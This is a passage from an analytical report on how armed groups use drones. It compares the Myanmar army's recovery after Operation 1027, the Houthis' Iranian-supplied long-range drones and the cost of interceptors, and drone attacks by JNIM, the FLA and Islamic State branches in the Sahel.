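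Besides buying drones and jammers, the army benefited from Chinese pressure on the rebels, a sharp increase in air strikes and a large influx of conscripts. All of these changes came within about eighteen months of Operation 1027, so we can't tell from their timing alone which mattered most.

The effect of Chinese pressure is the easiest to see. China moved from rough neutrality to open support for the army because it feared for its pipelines and trade routes. ISP-Myanmar credits Chinese mediation for the return of three of the 22 towns, Lashio, Mogok and Mongmit, and military offensives for the other 19. The rebels gave back Lashio, their greatest prize, under an agreement. The count of three probably understates China's influence. The Associated Press' *Myanmar's military says it has recaptured a key central town* (2025) reported that Chinese-brokered ceasefires slowed the rebels in Shan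 State and let the army retake other places, including Nawnghkio, which ISP-Myanmar counts as a military success. Arnold adds that the Brotherhood armies mostly stopped once they held their home areas, partly because China wanted them to.

The army's conventional air strikes rose from 197 between January and May 2023 to 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in 2025, according to ACLED. But the number had already tripled by early 2024, when the army was losing towns faster than ever, so air strikes alone can't have been enough to bring about its recovery. Many rebels still feared them most. A fighter quoted in Burma News International's *Junta regains lost territories after election* named both bombs and drones as problems, but said that air strikes "caused us the most trouble".

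The shadow government's figures support this. Sterman (2026), in *Under the New Logic of Drone Warfare*, cites its count of more than 7,500 air strikes by the army since the start of 2025, compared with 1,459 drone strikes. It also counted more than 1,600 strikes from motorised paragliders and other crewed light aircraft. The shadow government is a party to the war, but it has no obvious reason to play down drones in particular. If its count is roughly right, the army dropped bombs more often from paragliders and light aircraft than from the drones it had bought in such numbers.

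However, these counts leave out some of what drones do. Su Mon, an ACLED analyst, told The Star that reconnaissance drones increasingly guide the army's conventional air strikes. When a jet hits a target that a drone found, the attack counts only as an air strike.

Conscription began in February 2024. Arnold writes that the army put more than 70,000 conscripts into its 2025 offensives and that they were a major reason for its recovery. But ACLED said in July 2025 that conscription still wasn't replacing the army's losses. Both could be right if the army had enough men for a few concentrated attacks but too few to garrison the countryside. That would also explain why it regained a much larger share of towns than of territory.

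The evidence that drones made a difference is strongest for particular battles. At Bhamo, a town in Kachin State that rebels attacked in December 2024, ACLED found that army drones with night vision and thermal cameras greatly slowed the rebels' advance. The Kachin Independence Army blamed the army's air power more broadly. At Falam, in the west, the army jammed the rebels' drones and bombed from jets around the clock. The jamming stopped the drones, but the rebels still took the besieged base with small arms.

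The army's drones and jammers clearly ended the rebels' lead in drone warfare, but it's much less clear that they were the reason the army retook the towns. It regained at least three through Chinese diplomacy and most of the others through ground assaults with heavy air support, in which drones were one part.

### Late 2026

The army has kept attacking. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) describes large ground assaults concentrated in a few areas, with air and drone support, and groups of two to five jets repeatedly bombing a single target. In November, state media said troops had taken a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, according to ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026).

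Elsewhere the army has stalled or lost ground. Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported on 4 December that the army had achieved little in Rakhine, the western state where the Arakan Army is strongest. Ten days earlier, DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported that Kachin forces had cut an army supply route from Mandalay. DVB's *Military sends convoy to Mogok as clashes persist one year after handover* (2026) reported that fighting continues even around Mogok, which the rebels handed over a year ago.

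The rebels still use drones, though more selectively. On 10 September they sent six against Mandalay airport, which shares its site with an air base. The government said it intercepted all six and they did no damage (Xinhua, 2026, *Airport in Myanmar's Mandalay attacked by drones*), while the resistance said it hit the base (Rising, 2026, *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base*). Either way, the airport closed for two days. Rebels have also attacked the transport helicopters that supply cut-off garrisons, and released footage of drones striking one in June. The Midgard OSINT Review (2026, *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone*) argues that more such losses would make isolated positions not worth holding, though it has low confidence in the individual damage claims.

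The rebels have also copied the army's use of jamming against drones. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reported that in September the Arakan Army used electronic warfare to bring down army drones near a besieged base in the Magway region, including large ones carrying food and ammunition to the trapped troops.

### The four questions

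1. **What did the rebels gain, and how late?** They gained a substitute for an air force about five years after Islamic State had shown how to make one. Against their actual opponent they were early, because the army took two more years to start buying commercial drones in bulk.

2. **Which complements did they need?** A militia could harass an outpost with a few thousand dollars and some videos. Taking towns needed the ethnic armies' infantry, money and planning, as well as ammunition and an open Chinese market. The last two depended on a foreign government's tolerance, which the rebels lost when their success began to threaten its interests.

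3. **How did the opponent answer?** It copied, jammed and asked its patron to cut off supplies. This took about three years from the first rebel strike. A better-run army might have needed less time, and one without China behind it might have needed more.

4. **Who was relatively stronger afterwards?** At the end of 2024 the rebels were far stronger against the army than before the drones. By the end of 2026 they had lost their lead in drones and some of their momentum, but in the middle of the year they still held 79 of the 101 towns and about nine-tenths of the land they had taken. States can catch up through mass purchase, as the army did, and still fail to undo what a group achieved while it was ahead.

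## The Houthis: long-range drones supplied by a state

The Houthis, a religious and political movement from northern Yemen, have kept their gains from drones longer than Islamic State or Myanmar's rebels did. They seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014, and the next year Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) led a coalition into the war against them. According to *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a study of how the group arms itself by the Century Foundation, a US think tank, their best weapons at the time were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. About a decade later they were launching drones at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away.

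Most of these are fixed-wing, one-way attack drones. The Houthis often fire them alongside ballistic and cruise missiles, so it is hard to separate the drones' effects from the missiles'. Unlike the previous two groups, the Houthis also have a state sponsor, Iran.

### Iranian designs and commercial engines

In November 2016 a Houthi drone crash-landed near Aden's airport. The Houthis called the model the Qasef-1 and said they had designed and built it themselves. Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017) concluded that Iran had made these drones and supplied them in batches, and that the Houthis and their allies had used them to disable the coalition's Patriot air defence systems. *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* (2020), also by Conflict Armament Research, found the Qasef-1 virtually identical to an Iranian drone, the Ababil-T. The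 Qasef-1's engine was an ordinary two-cylinder petrol model.

Gyroscopes in Houthi drones provided further evidence of a link to Iran. PBS's *Devices found in missiles, Yemen drones link Iran to attacks* reports that Conflict Armament Research's experts had never seen this type in any drone made outside Iran. UN investigators found the same type in two Houthi models and a similar one in an Iranian drone that the United States had recovered in Afghanistan, but said only that the manufacturer was unknown. The UN's more cautious account is useful because the UAE, which was fighting the Houthis, had helped pay for Conflict Armament Research's report.

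The Houthis began to assemble weapons themselves in about 2018, and investigators noticed because the workmanship got worse. The Century Foundation team compiled a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures of goods bound for the group. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80 per cent of the items were parts, raw materials or other manufacturing supplies rather than complete weapons. The share of items from Iran fell from 37.5 per cent between 2015 and 2018 to 21 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while the share from China rose from 5 to 35 per cent.

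These percentages partly reflect where inspectors look. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but over the whole war their opponents have captured only five motors for such missiles, all in one shipment, so a great deal of Iranian equipment must be missing from the database. When air strikes damaged the Houthi port of Hodeidah in 2025, container ships diverted to Aden, where the government's customs officers found more contraband, much of it from China.

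Seizures show that the group can also buy drone parts commercially. In January 2025, customs officers found five drone engines and five flight controllers in a Chinese consignment declared as fabric, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). The engines were the same make as the one in the drone that crashed in 2016.

The designs remain Iranian. An arms expert commissioned by the Century Foundation found an Iranian counterpart for every major Houthi missile and aerial drone. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* examined more than 800 missile and drone parts from seizures in 2024 and 2025, and found that Iran was still supplying the group. *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that some of the parts carried the weapons' Iranian names rather than their Houthi ones. Iran and its allies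 also train the Houthis. At least 30 Houthi operatives took a drone and missile course in Syria in 2023, and more than 70 technicians attended one in Iraq the following year.

### From Abu Dhabi to the Red Sea

On 17 January 2022 the Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi, in the UAE, from well over a thousand kilometres away, killing three people and wounding six. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2023) called the attack unprecedented. It came during four months of heavier drone and missile attacks on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and a truce followed in April. The Century Foundation argues that such attacks helped push both Gulf states to seek a way out of the war. But the UAE had already withdrawn most of its troops in 2019, and the ground war had reached a stalemate, so the attacks were probably one reason among several.

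In late 2023 the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea and firing at Israel, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. Over two years they carried out more than 115 attacks on commercial and naval ships and sank four of them. The last two sank in early July 2025, and several of their crew died. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70 per cent as shipping companies sent their vessels around southern Africa, which added about two weeks to each voyage. The average cost of transporting a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024.

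The Houthis also shot down American drones. The Century Foundation puts the losses at up to 25 Reapers, worth more than $750 million, and says the group used an Iranian surface-to-air missile. The Houthis claimed 22 shootdowns between October 2023 and April 2025. They repeatedly used a weapon from their sponsor to destroy the kind of aircraft that the Gillis thought only rich states could field effectively. Calcara and colleagues described this kind of rebalancing by an outside power.

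From March to May 2025 the United States carried out its largest air campaign against the Houthis. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reports more than 800 strikes in one passage and more than 1,000 in another, while the Houthis counted over 1,712. One strike hit a migrant detention centre and killed at least 68 people. US officials estimated that Houthi missile launches fell sharply and that drone launches also fell. But military experts from several countries told the Panel that the campaign had a limited effect on the group's capabilities. The loss of weapons stores hurt the most, and the deaths of drone operators and assembly workers also had some effect, but the group still knew how to build the weapons.

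Oman mediated a ceasefire on 6 May, in which the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American and British assets but kept the right to attack Israel and ships connected with it. The Century Foundation thinks the Houthis had arguably fought the United States to a standstill, partly because the United States had lost two fighter jets. Some US officials told its researchers that the Trump administration believed the Houthis had capitulated. Neither view fits the terms very well. The United States ended the attacks on its own ships, a real gain, but two months later the Houthis sank two merchant ships in the waters that the US Navy had come to protect.

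### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Houthis waited a month before firing missiles at Israel, and paused when a ceasefire took effect. In July they began attacking Saudi Arabia, which was sending more of its oil through Red Sea ports because Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz. On 23 July they said they had attacked two Saudi tankers, as oil rose above $100 a barrel (Associated Press, *Yemen's Houthis attack Saudi tankers in the Red Sea*, 2026). Two days later they claimed attacks on oil facilities at Jizan and Yanbu (Satter and Papadimas, *Iran war spreads to Red Sea and Caspian*, 2026). In August they reportedly killed six people on a cargo ship, the first deaths at sea since they had joined the war in earnest (CSIS, *The Houthis Enter the Iran War and Everything Gets Worse*, 2026).

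By November the Houthis were regularly attacking Riyadh. Al-Monitor's *Houthis say hit two Saudi ports in response to coalition strikes* (2026) reported that one attack hit the tallest tower in the capital's financial district and wounded 11 people. The Houthis then claimed attacks on the ports of Jeddah and Jazan, though the coalition confirmed only minor damage at Jazan.

Xinhua's *Houthis claim fresh strikes on Saudi Arabia amid battlefield gains in Yemen* (2026) reports that the Houthis also claimed drone strikes on two pumping stations of the East-West Pipeline, while the coalition reported shooting down drones over the regions of Mecca and Medina. Nobody could verify either side's claims. The evidence on the ground fighting was clearer, because government-aligned forces themselves announced their withdrawal from positions overlooking the Bab al-Mandab strait, the southern entrance to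 the Red Sea. Cheriyan's *Saudi-led coalition launches response as Houthis threaten strikes targeting Riyadh* (2026) reports that on 5 December the coalition confirmed that a ballistic missile had struck a pier on the Saudi island of Farasan, and that the Houthis threatened more strikes on Riyadh.

### What an interceptor is worth

Commentators often compare the price of a drone with the price of the missile that stops it. Estimates for Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone with a range similar to that of the Houthis' drones, usually fall between $20,000 and $50,000. The SM-2, a standard air defence missile on US warships, costs about $2 million. If a Houthi drone costs $30,000, the defender pays about 67 times as much per shot and seems bound to lose if the attacks go on long enough.

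But an interceptor's value to the defender depends on the damage it prevents, not on the drone's $30,000 price, so we also need to know how often interceptors work and what they protect.

The best count of interceptions covers missiles. Israel told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles at it between September 2024 and early July 2025. Israel intercepted 57, another 38 failed on their own and four hit, which leaves two unexplained. Israel therefore intercepted 56 per cent of all the missiles fired, and 90 per cent of those that didn't fail on their own.

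Suppose an SM-2 also stops nine drones out of ten. Firing one is then worth the money if the drone would otherwise do more than about $2.2 million of damage on average ($2 million divided by 0.9). A tanker carrying a million barrels of oil at $100 a barrel has a $100 million cargo, so the shot pays for itself if the drone has more than a 2.2 per cent chance of destroying that cargo. If interceptors stopped only 37 per cent of drones, the rate for attacks in Haugstvedt's dataset, the chance would have to be above 5.4 per cent.

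The Houthis sank four ships in more than 115 attacks, or about 3.5 per cent, and many attacks involved several weapons, so the chance of any one weapon sinking a ship was lower. Whether to fire an SM-2 to protect a tanker is therefore a closer decision than the value of the cargo suggests, although this calculation leaves out the ship, the crew and the risk of an oil spill. A US destroyer costs more than $2 billion and carries about 300 people, so a one-in-900 chance of losing it is enough to justify firing the missile. Defenders can also shoot down some drones with guns or small guided rockets, which cost far less than an SM-2.

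The price per shot also doesn't reflect two of the defender's problems. The first is that a defender can run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. In January 2026 the United States approved the sale of 730 Patriot missiles to Saudi Arabia for $9 billion including related equipment, or about $12 million each. The Houthis claimed 1,679 attacks by missile, drone and boat in the 20 months to July 2025. If they attacked Saudi Arabia at that rate and it used one Patriot against each attack, the order would last less than nine months.

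Interceptors also could do little to prevent most of the economic damage, which came from shipping companies' decisions to avoid the Red Sea. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen says that Egypt lost about $800 million a month in canal fees. It also says that fees fell by more than 70 per cent from about $10 billion a year, which would put the loss closer to $600 million a month. Even the lower figure equals the price of 20,000 drones at $30,000 each.

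Egypt wasn't the Houthis' enemy, however, and its losses didn't amount to a defeat for Israel, which continued its war in Gaza for two years despite the attacks on shipping.

### Diffusion or a state's power at second hand

The Houthis fit Kreps's exception, a group that got military technology from a supplier. If they could attack only while Iran kept sending weapons, their drones would be better described as part of Iran's power than as a case of diffusion. The best available test is what happened when their opponents disrupted the supply.

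The coalition restricted shipping to Houthi ports from 2015 and stopped international flights to Sana'a in 2016. Yemeni officers told the Century Foundation that efforts to stop the arms traffic were most effective between 2018 and 2020. In those years the Houthis began to assemble drones from parts, which are easier to hide among ordinary cargo than complete weapons. In January 2024 an alleged US cyberattack disabled an Iranian ship that Western officials believed was helping to direct the traffic. The ships gathered around it moved to Somali waters, and by 2025 a different group of ships was sailing to Houthi ports.

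In June 2025 government-aligned forces seized 750 tons of weapons, parts and chemicals on one boat, the largest Iranian shipment to the Houthis on record. According to these forces, the crew said the boat had made the same trip twelve times in eighteen months. Within weeks of the seizure, the Houthis sank the two merchant ships.

The 2026 war has been a harder test because Iran itself came under attack. Nine months after the bombing began, the Houthis were still hitting Saudi ports and the Saudi capital. But we don't know how much Iran sent them during the war, or how many of the weapons they fired in November had arrived before February.

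The supply did not stop completely in any of these cases, so they show only that the group can survive partial disruption. If Iran stopped supplying the Houthis altogether, they could probably go on building drones, because they buy many of the engines and electronics commercially and have learned to make the bodies. They still depend on Iran for missile motors and guidance, so they would probably run short of ballistic missiles once their stocks were gone.

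Supplying the Houthis also doesn't mean that Iran chooses their targets. AGSI's *Why the Houthis Entered the War* calls the group's entry into the 2026 war a calculated choice. DW's *Houthi strikes threaten to pull Yemen into Middle East war* (2026) says the group hopes to win control of port cities near Bab al-Mandab and is under pressure at home. The Houthis waited a month before joining the war, which also suggests that they don't simply follow Iranian orders, though Iran may have asked them to wait.

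The Houthis have begun to pass on their knowledge. Official sources told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that a detained member of al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, had said two Houthi engineers travelled to Somalia to teach its fighters how to adapt drones. He also said he had helped nearly 400 Somalis go to Yemen for training. By mid-2025 al-Shabaab could use drones for surveillance and was trying, with Houthi help, to develop the ability to attack with them. In Cronin's history, the AK-47 spread in much the same way.

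### The four questions

The Houthis became able to strike capital cities and shipping far from their territory. They also got new weapons soon after Iran did. The boat captured in June 2025 carried parts for an anti-drone missile that Iran had unveiled only months earlier. The Houthis were also flying Sammad drones, which experts believe Iran designed, before anyone had identified the type in Iran's own arsenal.

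Iran supplied most of the complements that the Houthis couldn't buy, above all designs, training and guidance systems. But the Houthis also relied on their tax base and location, which Iran couldn't supply. They collect taxes and customs duties from much of Yemen's population. Their coast lies beside the route to the Suez Canal, which handles about 15 per cent of world trade, so their drones had much more effect than they would have had in a landlocked province.

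Nothing the Houthis' opponents tried removed the threat for long. They used interceptors, blockades, sanctions and several bombing campaigns, including an Israeli raid in 2025 that killed most of the Houthis' civilian government. Saudi Arabia in 2022 and the United States in 2025 also reached truces that left the group with its weapons.

The Houthis are much stronger against Yemen's government than they were in 2014, but drones are only part of the reason, because their opponents have also fought each other. Saudi Arabia can still do the Houthis more damage than they can do to it. By the Houthis' own count, it carried out 75 air and missile strikes in one 24-hour period in November 2026. But Saudi Arabia can't reliably protect its capital or its oil ports, which the Houthis could never have threatened with grenades and anti-tank missiles. The Houthis have kept this gain for almost five years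 since the attack on Abu Dhabi, through several rounds of countermeasures. This is strong evidence that an armed group can keep a relative gain against richer states, but it applies only to groups backed by a state.

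## Armed groups in the Sahel and Lake Chad Basin, 2023 to 2026

West Africa is a test of what cheap drones can do for armed groups that have no supplier like Iran and fight some of the world's poorest states. The Sahel is the dry belt along the southern edge of the Sahara, and the Lake Chad Basin is the area around Lake Chad, where Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon meet.

Four groups in the region fly armed drones. The most active is Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate, which fights mainly in Mali and Burkina Faso. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist movement in northern Mali, has a tactical alliance with JNIM. The other two are branches of Islamic State: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), around Lake Chad, and Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP), further west. French troops and UN peacekeepers supported Mali's government for years,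 but soldiers took power in coups in 2020 and 2021 and turned to Russia. Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (2026) puts Russia's Africa Corps in Mali at about 2,500 men.

### The record and its gaps

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) contains the fullest record of these groups' drone use. The study, written for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, covers 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. Lyammouri and Milnes drew on ACLED, press reports, analysts who verify where videos were filmed, and the groups' own posts. An AI model extracted the details of each attack and flagged inconsistencies for an analyst to review. Where reports didn't give the number of drones or the pilot's skill, Lyammouri and Milnes estimated a range.

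Many of the reports contain few details, and the time of day is known for only 75 of the 245 attacks. Armed groups like to publish their successes, so the record probably misses many drones that crashed, got lost or hit nothing.

Another count suggests that the total is uncertain too. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives ACLED figures up to mid-November 2026. JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks since 2023, or 235 together with the FLA and its predecessors, and ISWAP had carried out 15. The total of 250 is barely more than Lyammouri and Milnes had counted four months earlier, although the attacks had continued in between, so the two counts must use different definitions of an attack.

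### From dropped explosives to fibre-optic drones

JNIM carried out its first drone attack in September 2023, when a quadcopter dropped two explosives on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither went off. The table lists the main steps for each group, with dates from Lyammouri and Milnes.

| Group | First armed drone attack | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| JNIM | September 2023, Mali | FPV drones, February 2025; one-way attacks, April 2025; drone and ground assault across a border, June 2025 |
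| FLA | July 2024, Mali | FPV drones with anti-armour warheads, June 2025; fibre-optic drones, July 2025; about 25 drones in one attack, March 2026 |
| ISWAP | December 2024, Nigeria | Three drones at once, December 2025; drone and ground assault on a fortified base, January 2026 |
| ISSP | January 2026, Niger | Began with a drone and ground assault on the country's main air base |

According to Lawfare, a US publication on national security, ISWAP probably began experimenting with armed drones in 2022 or 2023, a year or two before its first attack. By late October 2025 it could attack Nigerian forces in four places at once, and *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role.

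ISSP's first attack was the most damaging in the record. Its fighters rode motorcycles into Niger's capital, Niamey, and attacked the base that housed most of the country's military aircraft. They damaged at least three hangars and set fire to an ammunition depot. Sources disagree about whether ISSP's drones struck anything or only watched the base and guided the attackers, who also had mortars.

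The FLA has the most advanced drones of the four, including fibre-optic ones, which jammers can't stop. In April 2026 two FLA drones reached an army position near Aguelhok, in northern Mali, that reportedly had a jammer, but only one exploded. Lyammouri and Milnes infer that the drones used optical fibre or some other way around jamming. Fibre-optic drones still account for less than 2 per cent of attacks in the region.

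### How skills passed from group to group

Lyammouri and Milnes find that one group may now adopt a capability as little as two months after another, though this is the fastest case. The FLA's predecessors carried out their first drone attack ten months after JNIM did, and ISWAP carried out its first five months after that.

It's also hard to date a group's first use of a method. An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the group's drone unit used one-way attack drones at the battle of Tinzaouaten in July 2024, which would be nine months before JNIM's first recorded use of them. But Lyammouri and Milnes describe the FLA's drone use in that battle as basic. When sources disagree this much, a lag of two months could easily be due to which uses happened to be reported.

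Outsiders taught some of these skills. The same spokesman said Ukrainians trained the separatists in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine has a motive, since the separatists fight Russians, but its foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups. The reporters couldn't identify the instructors. Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its African branches, according to UN experts. This record fits well with Chávez and Swed's finding that groups adopt drones when they have ties to others that already use them. However, nobody has established whether the FLA shared its Ukrainian training with JNIM.

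JNIM's drone capability seems to have stopped advancing. *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes 2025) presented the group as a pioneer and the only one in Africa known to sustain drone warfare across three countries. A year later, Lyammouri and Milnes found that JNIM had shown no new capability for more than a year and was increasingly using drones to drop explosives instead of crashing the drones into targets. They think this may be a sensible choice, because a drone that drops its explosives can be reused.

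Evidence from after their study complicates this a little, because analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that JNIM had increased its one-way attacks in 2026. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) reports that JNIM claimed a 28 September ambush near Niono, in central Mali, that began with drones, followed by a ground assault, and killed at least four Russians. But JNIM already had these methods in 2025, so it may be using them more often without having learned new ones.

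### The attack on Gao

On 11 March 2026, in the largest drone attack recorded in the region, the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against an army camp at Gao airport in northern Mali. A Russian air defence system at the camp reportedly shot down 12 drones from the first wave but none from the second. Satellite images from the next day show no major damage, which agrees with the Malian army's account.

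Lyammouri and Milnes, like press reports, call the attack a swarm, but a footnote explains that they mean a large coordinated launch. NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security use the word only for drones that act autonomously and communicate with one another in flight. This attack does not fit that definition, because human pilots, apparently 18 of them, flew the drones. Lyammouri and Milnes also describe pilots adjusting a drone's "lock" on a moving target, which may or may not involve terminal guidance software.

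The FLA had 18 pilots for 25 drones, so it would need roughly twice as many trained people to launch an attack twice as large. Software that let one person direct dozens of drones would remove this limit. Lyammouri and Milnes record no use of such software in the region.

The estimate of the preparation behind the attack is based on what Ukrainian drone schools report, adjusted for conditions in the Sahel such as heat, dust and a lack of flight simulators. By this estimate, the pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training in total and lost or wore out about 180 drones in practice, with some 54 people supporting them. That is about 480 hours per pilot, or twelve weeks of full-time work, far more than a 30-day course could provide. Nobody has observed this training in Mali, so the accuracy of these numbers depends on how well the comparison with Ukraine holds.

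At $500 each, the 180 practice drones and the 25 used in the attack would have cost only about $100,000, but the FLA had not repeated an attack on this scale by July. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones, rather than a lack of skill, now limits the groups. The groups have used every advanced tactic, but none of them often. FLA footage of the fighting in the city of Kidal that April, which was part of the biggest rebel offensive in years, shows only four drone strikes.

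Milnes gave some of the reasons at a conference covered in Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026): heat, sand and failing batteries destroy drones, and replacements are hard to get into the desert. ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, notes that porous borders and weak import controls make smuggling easier. But smugglers can't supply drones on the scale of a factory. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and these groups would need an industry or a state sponsor to approach that number.

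The argument is more convincing for the FLA than for the other groups. Lyammouri and Milnes rated the pilots' skill as basic in 43 per cent of the 2025 attacks where they could judge it, down from 71 per cent in 2024, though basic was still the largest category. They also list a shortage of operators among the likely reasons for the small number of strikes at Kidal. Lack of skill probably still limits many of the region's drone units, though less each year.

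### Defences that were hardly there

Defenders used counter-drone equipment in ten of the 245 incidents, or 4 per cent. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the study Lyammouri and Milnes call Gao the only documented case in which an active counter-drone system engaged a group's drones. In another 18 incidents, soldiers or aircraft shot at the drones and brought down five. Attackers' drones reached all four of the most heavily defended military sites in the study, and no counter-drone system is known to have engaged them.

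Across Haugstvedt's worldwide dataset, by contrast, defenders intercepted 37 per cent of attacks. Part of the gap must exist because that dataset includes rich defenders such as Israel and Saudi Arabia, and part because the groups tend to publicise attacks that worked. But selection seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the equipment was missing even at Niger's main air base.

Too few sites had defences for the record to show how well defences would work. Lyammouri and Milnes tried to estimate this with a program that simulates a year of attacks on a site, based on those in the record. It repeats the year 10,000 times, varying factors such as the number of drones, the pilots' skill and the dust in the air. They ran it for military bases, mines, pipelines and sites in cities, at four levels of defence.

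At a military base with no dedicated equipment, defenders stopped only 10 per cent of combined drone and ground assaults and 13 per cent of massed launches like the one at Gao. With about $150,000 of added equipment that soldiers carry, they stopped 29 per cent of combined assaults. This saved very few lives in these assaults, because the fighters on the ground usually kept attacking without their drone.

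The largest improvement came at the next level, an integrated system with radar, jammers and interceptors. It costs about $2 million to buy and $400,000 a year to run. In the model, it stopped 51 per cent of fibre-optic drones and 81 to 95 per cent of every other kind of attack. Average deaths at a base fell from 21 a year to about 3, and 86 years in 100 had no deaths. Expected losses fell by 48 to 89 per cent across the four types of site. They fell least at pipelines, because half the target is bare pipe that no fixed system can cover.

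The top level adds lasers and microwave weapons, which can disable several drones at once. It brought only a modest further improvement, and the authors recommend it mainly where fibre-optic drones or massed launches are likely. The integrated system in the model has six interceptors ready to fire, so an attack with 25 drones would exhaust them. Smoke grenades, at about $25 each, reduced casualties by 17 to 25 per cent at every level because pilots can't aim at people they can't see, but nobody in the record had used one against a drone.

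These results come from a model, and many of its inputs are guesses, such as how often ground fighters finish an assault after losing their drone. The study varied the uncertain inputs to see how much the results changed, which shows which guesses matter most but not whether they are right. The frequency of attacks affected the results more than any choice of equipment. The study calls its results illustrative and reliable for ranking the levels of defence, but tells buyers not to base a purchase on them.

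The ranking is plausible, and it suggests that much of the groups' success comes from attacking armies that lack equipment that already exists. Equipping one site costs about $4 million over five years, which is a small sum for a single air base. But an army with scattered posts would need to equip many of them, because the attackers choose which one to hit, and equipping 100 posts would cost about $400 million.

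### The governments' own drones

African governments were buying large armed drones well before JNIM's first attack. Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren’t the Solution to Africa’s Security Crises* reports that the number of purchases has risen every year since 2015, and especially fast since 2020. Nigeria has made the most purchases, with 18, followed by Algeria with 15 and Ethiopia with 12. One purchase often includes several aircraft. Most of the drones are medium-altitude long-endurance models such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2.

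The FLA couldn't easily shoot down TB2s, so it attacked the buildings from which crews control them, at Tessalit in September 2025 and at Kidal the following month. Pro-government sources dispute the damage at Tessalit. In April 2026 the FLA captured an intact control station at Kidal but didn't keep it. A count of a country's drones leaves out supporting infrastructure such as these stations, as Gillis warned.

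The region's armies seem to have few small drones. JNIM publishes lists of what it captures when it overruns a post, and Lyammouri and Milnes find that these lists almost always include no more than one government drone. Unlike Myanmar's army, Sahelian armies have not visibly bought quadcopters in bulk.

In late April 2026, JNIM and the FLA attacked across Mali, seized several towns and killed the defence minister at his home near the capital. Malian and Russian forces have responded mostly from the air. Air strikes in Mali rose from just under 7 a week before the attacks to nearly 16 after them, according to ACLED data reported by Reuters. The Africa Corps also brought in the Lancet, a Russian one-way attack drone, and used it with a surveillance drone at least ten times. Russian and Malian forces have since retaken some of the lost territory.

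At that rate, Mali would have more than 400 air strikes from May to mid-November. JNIM and the FLA carried out 235 drone attacks in four countries in more than three years. A few of the 400 may have been the rebels' own, but the difference is too large for that to matter. Governments still control the higher airspace but have lost control of the airspace nearest the ground, as the coalition did for a while in Mosul. Corey-Boulet and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they write that cheap drones have robbed governments of the air superiority they once had.

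Fighter aircraft may also be the best defence against combined assaults. In all six cases where aircraft engaged the attackers, the assault failed or got no further than the perimeter. Most of these cases were in Nigeria, which has a larger air force than its neighbours, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

More bombing has not brought governments close to winning. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* argues that armed drones rarely deliver victory, citing Sudan, where both sides gained ground with them and killed many civilians. ADF's *African Militaries’ Growing Drone Use Takes a Heavy Toll on Civilians* (2025) says drones have helped security forces make some key gains, but cites the British research group Drone Wars UK, which counted nearly 1,000 civilians killed in 50 incidents since late 2021.

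In Mali, deaths from air strikes rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60 after April. The government says its drones hit only terrorists. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026) disputes this with evidence from strikes on vehicles and markets or other places of trade. Conflict Insights Group, the research organisation that analysed the Russian strikes for Reuters, expects the civilian deaths to bring the insurgents recruits, but it offers no recruitment figures. Lyammouri and Milnes trace the wars to bad government, local grievances and disputes over who should rule, which drones can't fix.

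*Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026), a brief for the US Defense Department's Africa Center for Strategic Studies, concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage and that governments will need layered defences. The record supports this for small drones and the posts they attack, but less well for air power as a whole, because governments and their Russian partners still do far more damage from the air. allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) adds that African armies as well as armed groups are acquiring Ukrainian know-how, so the groups' advantage in small drones may shrink.

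### The four questions

Drones gave the groups a way to hit fortified posts, armoured vehicles and parked aircraft. The groups started late, as JNIM first dropped explosives from drones seven years after Islamic State's drones appeared over Mosul. But JNIM was flying FPV drones about two years after these became common in Ukraine, and the FLA's fibre-optic drones followed five months later.

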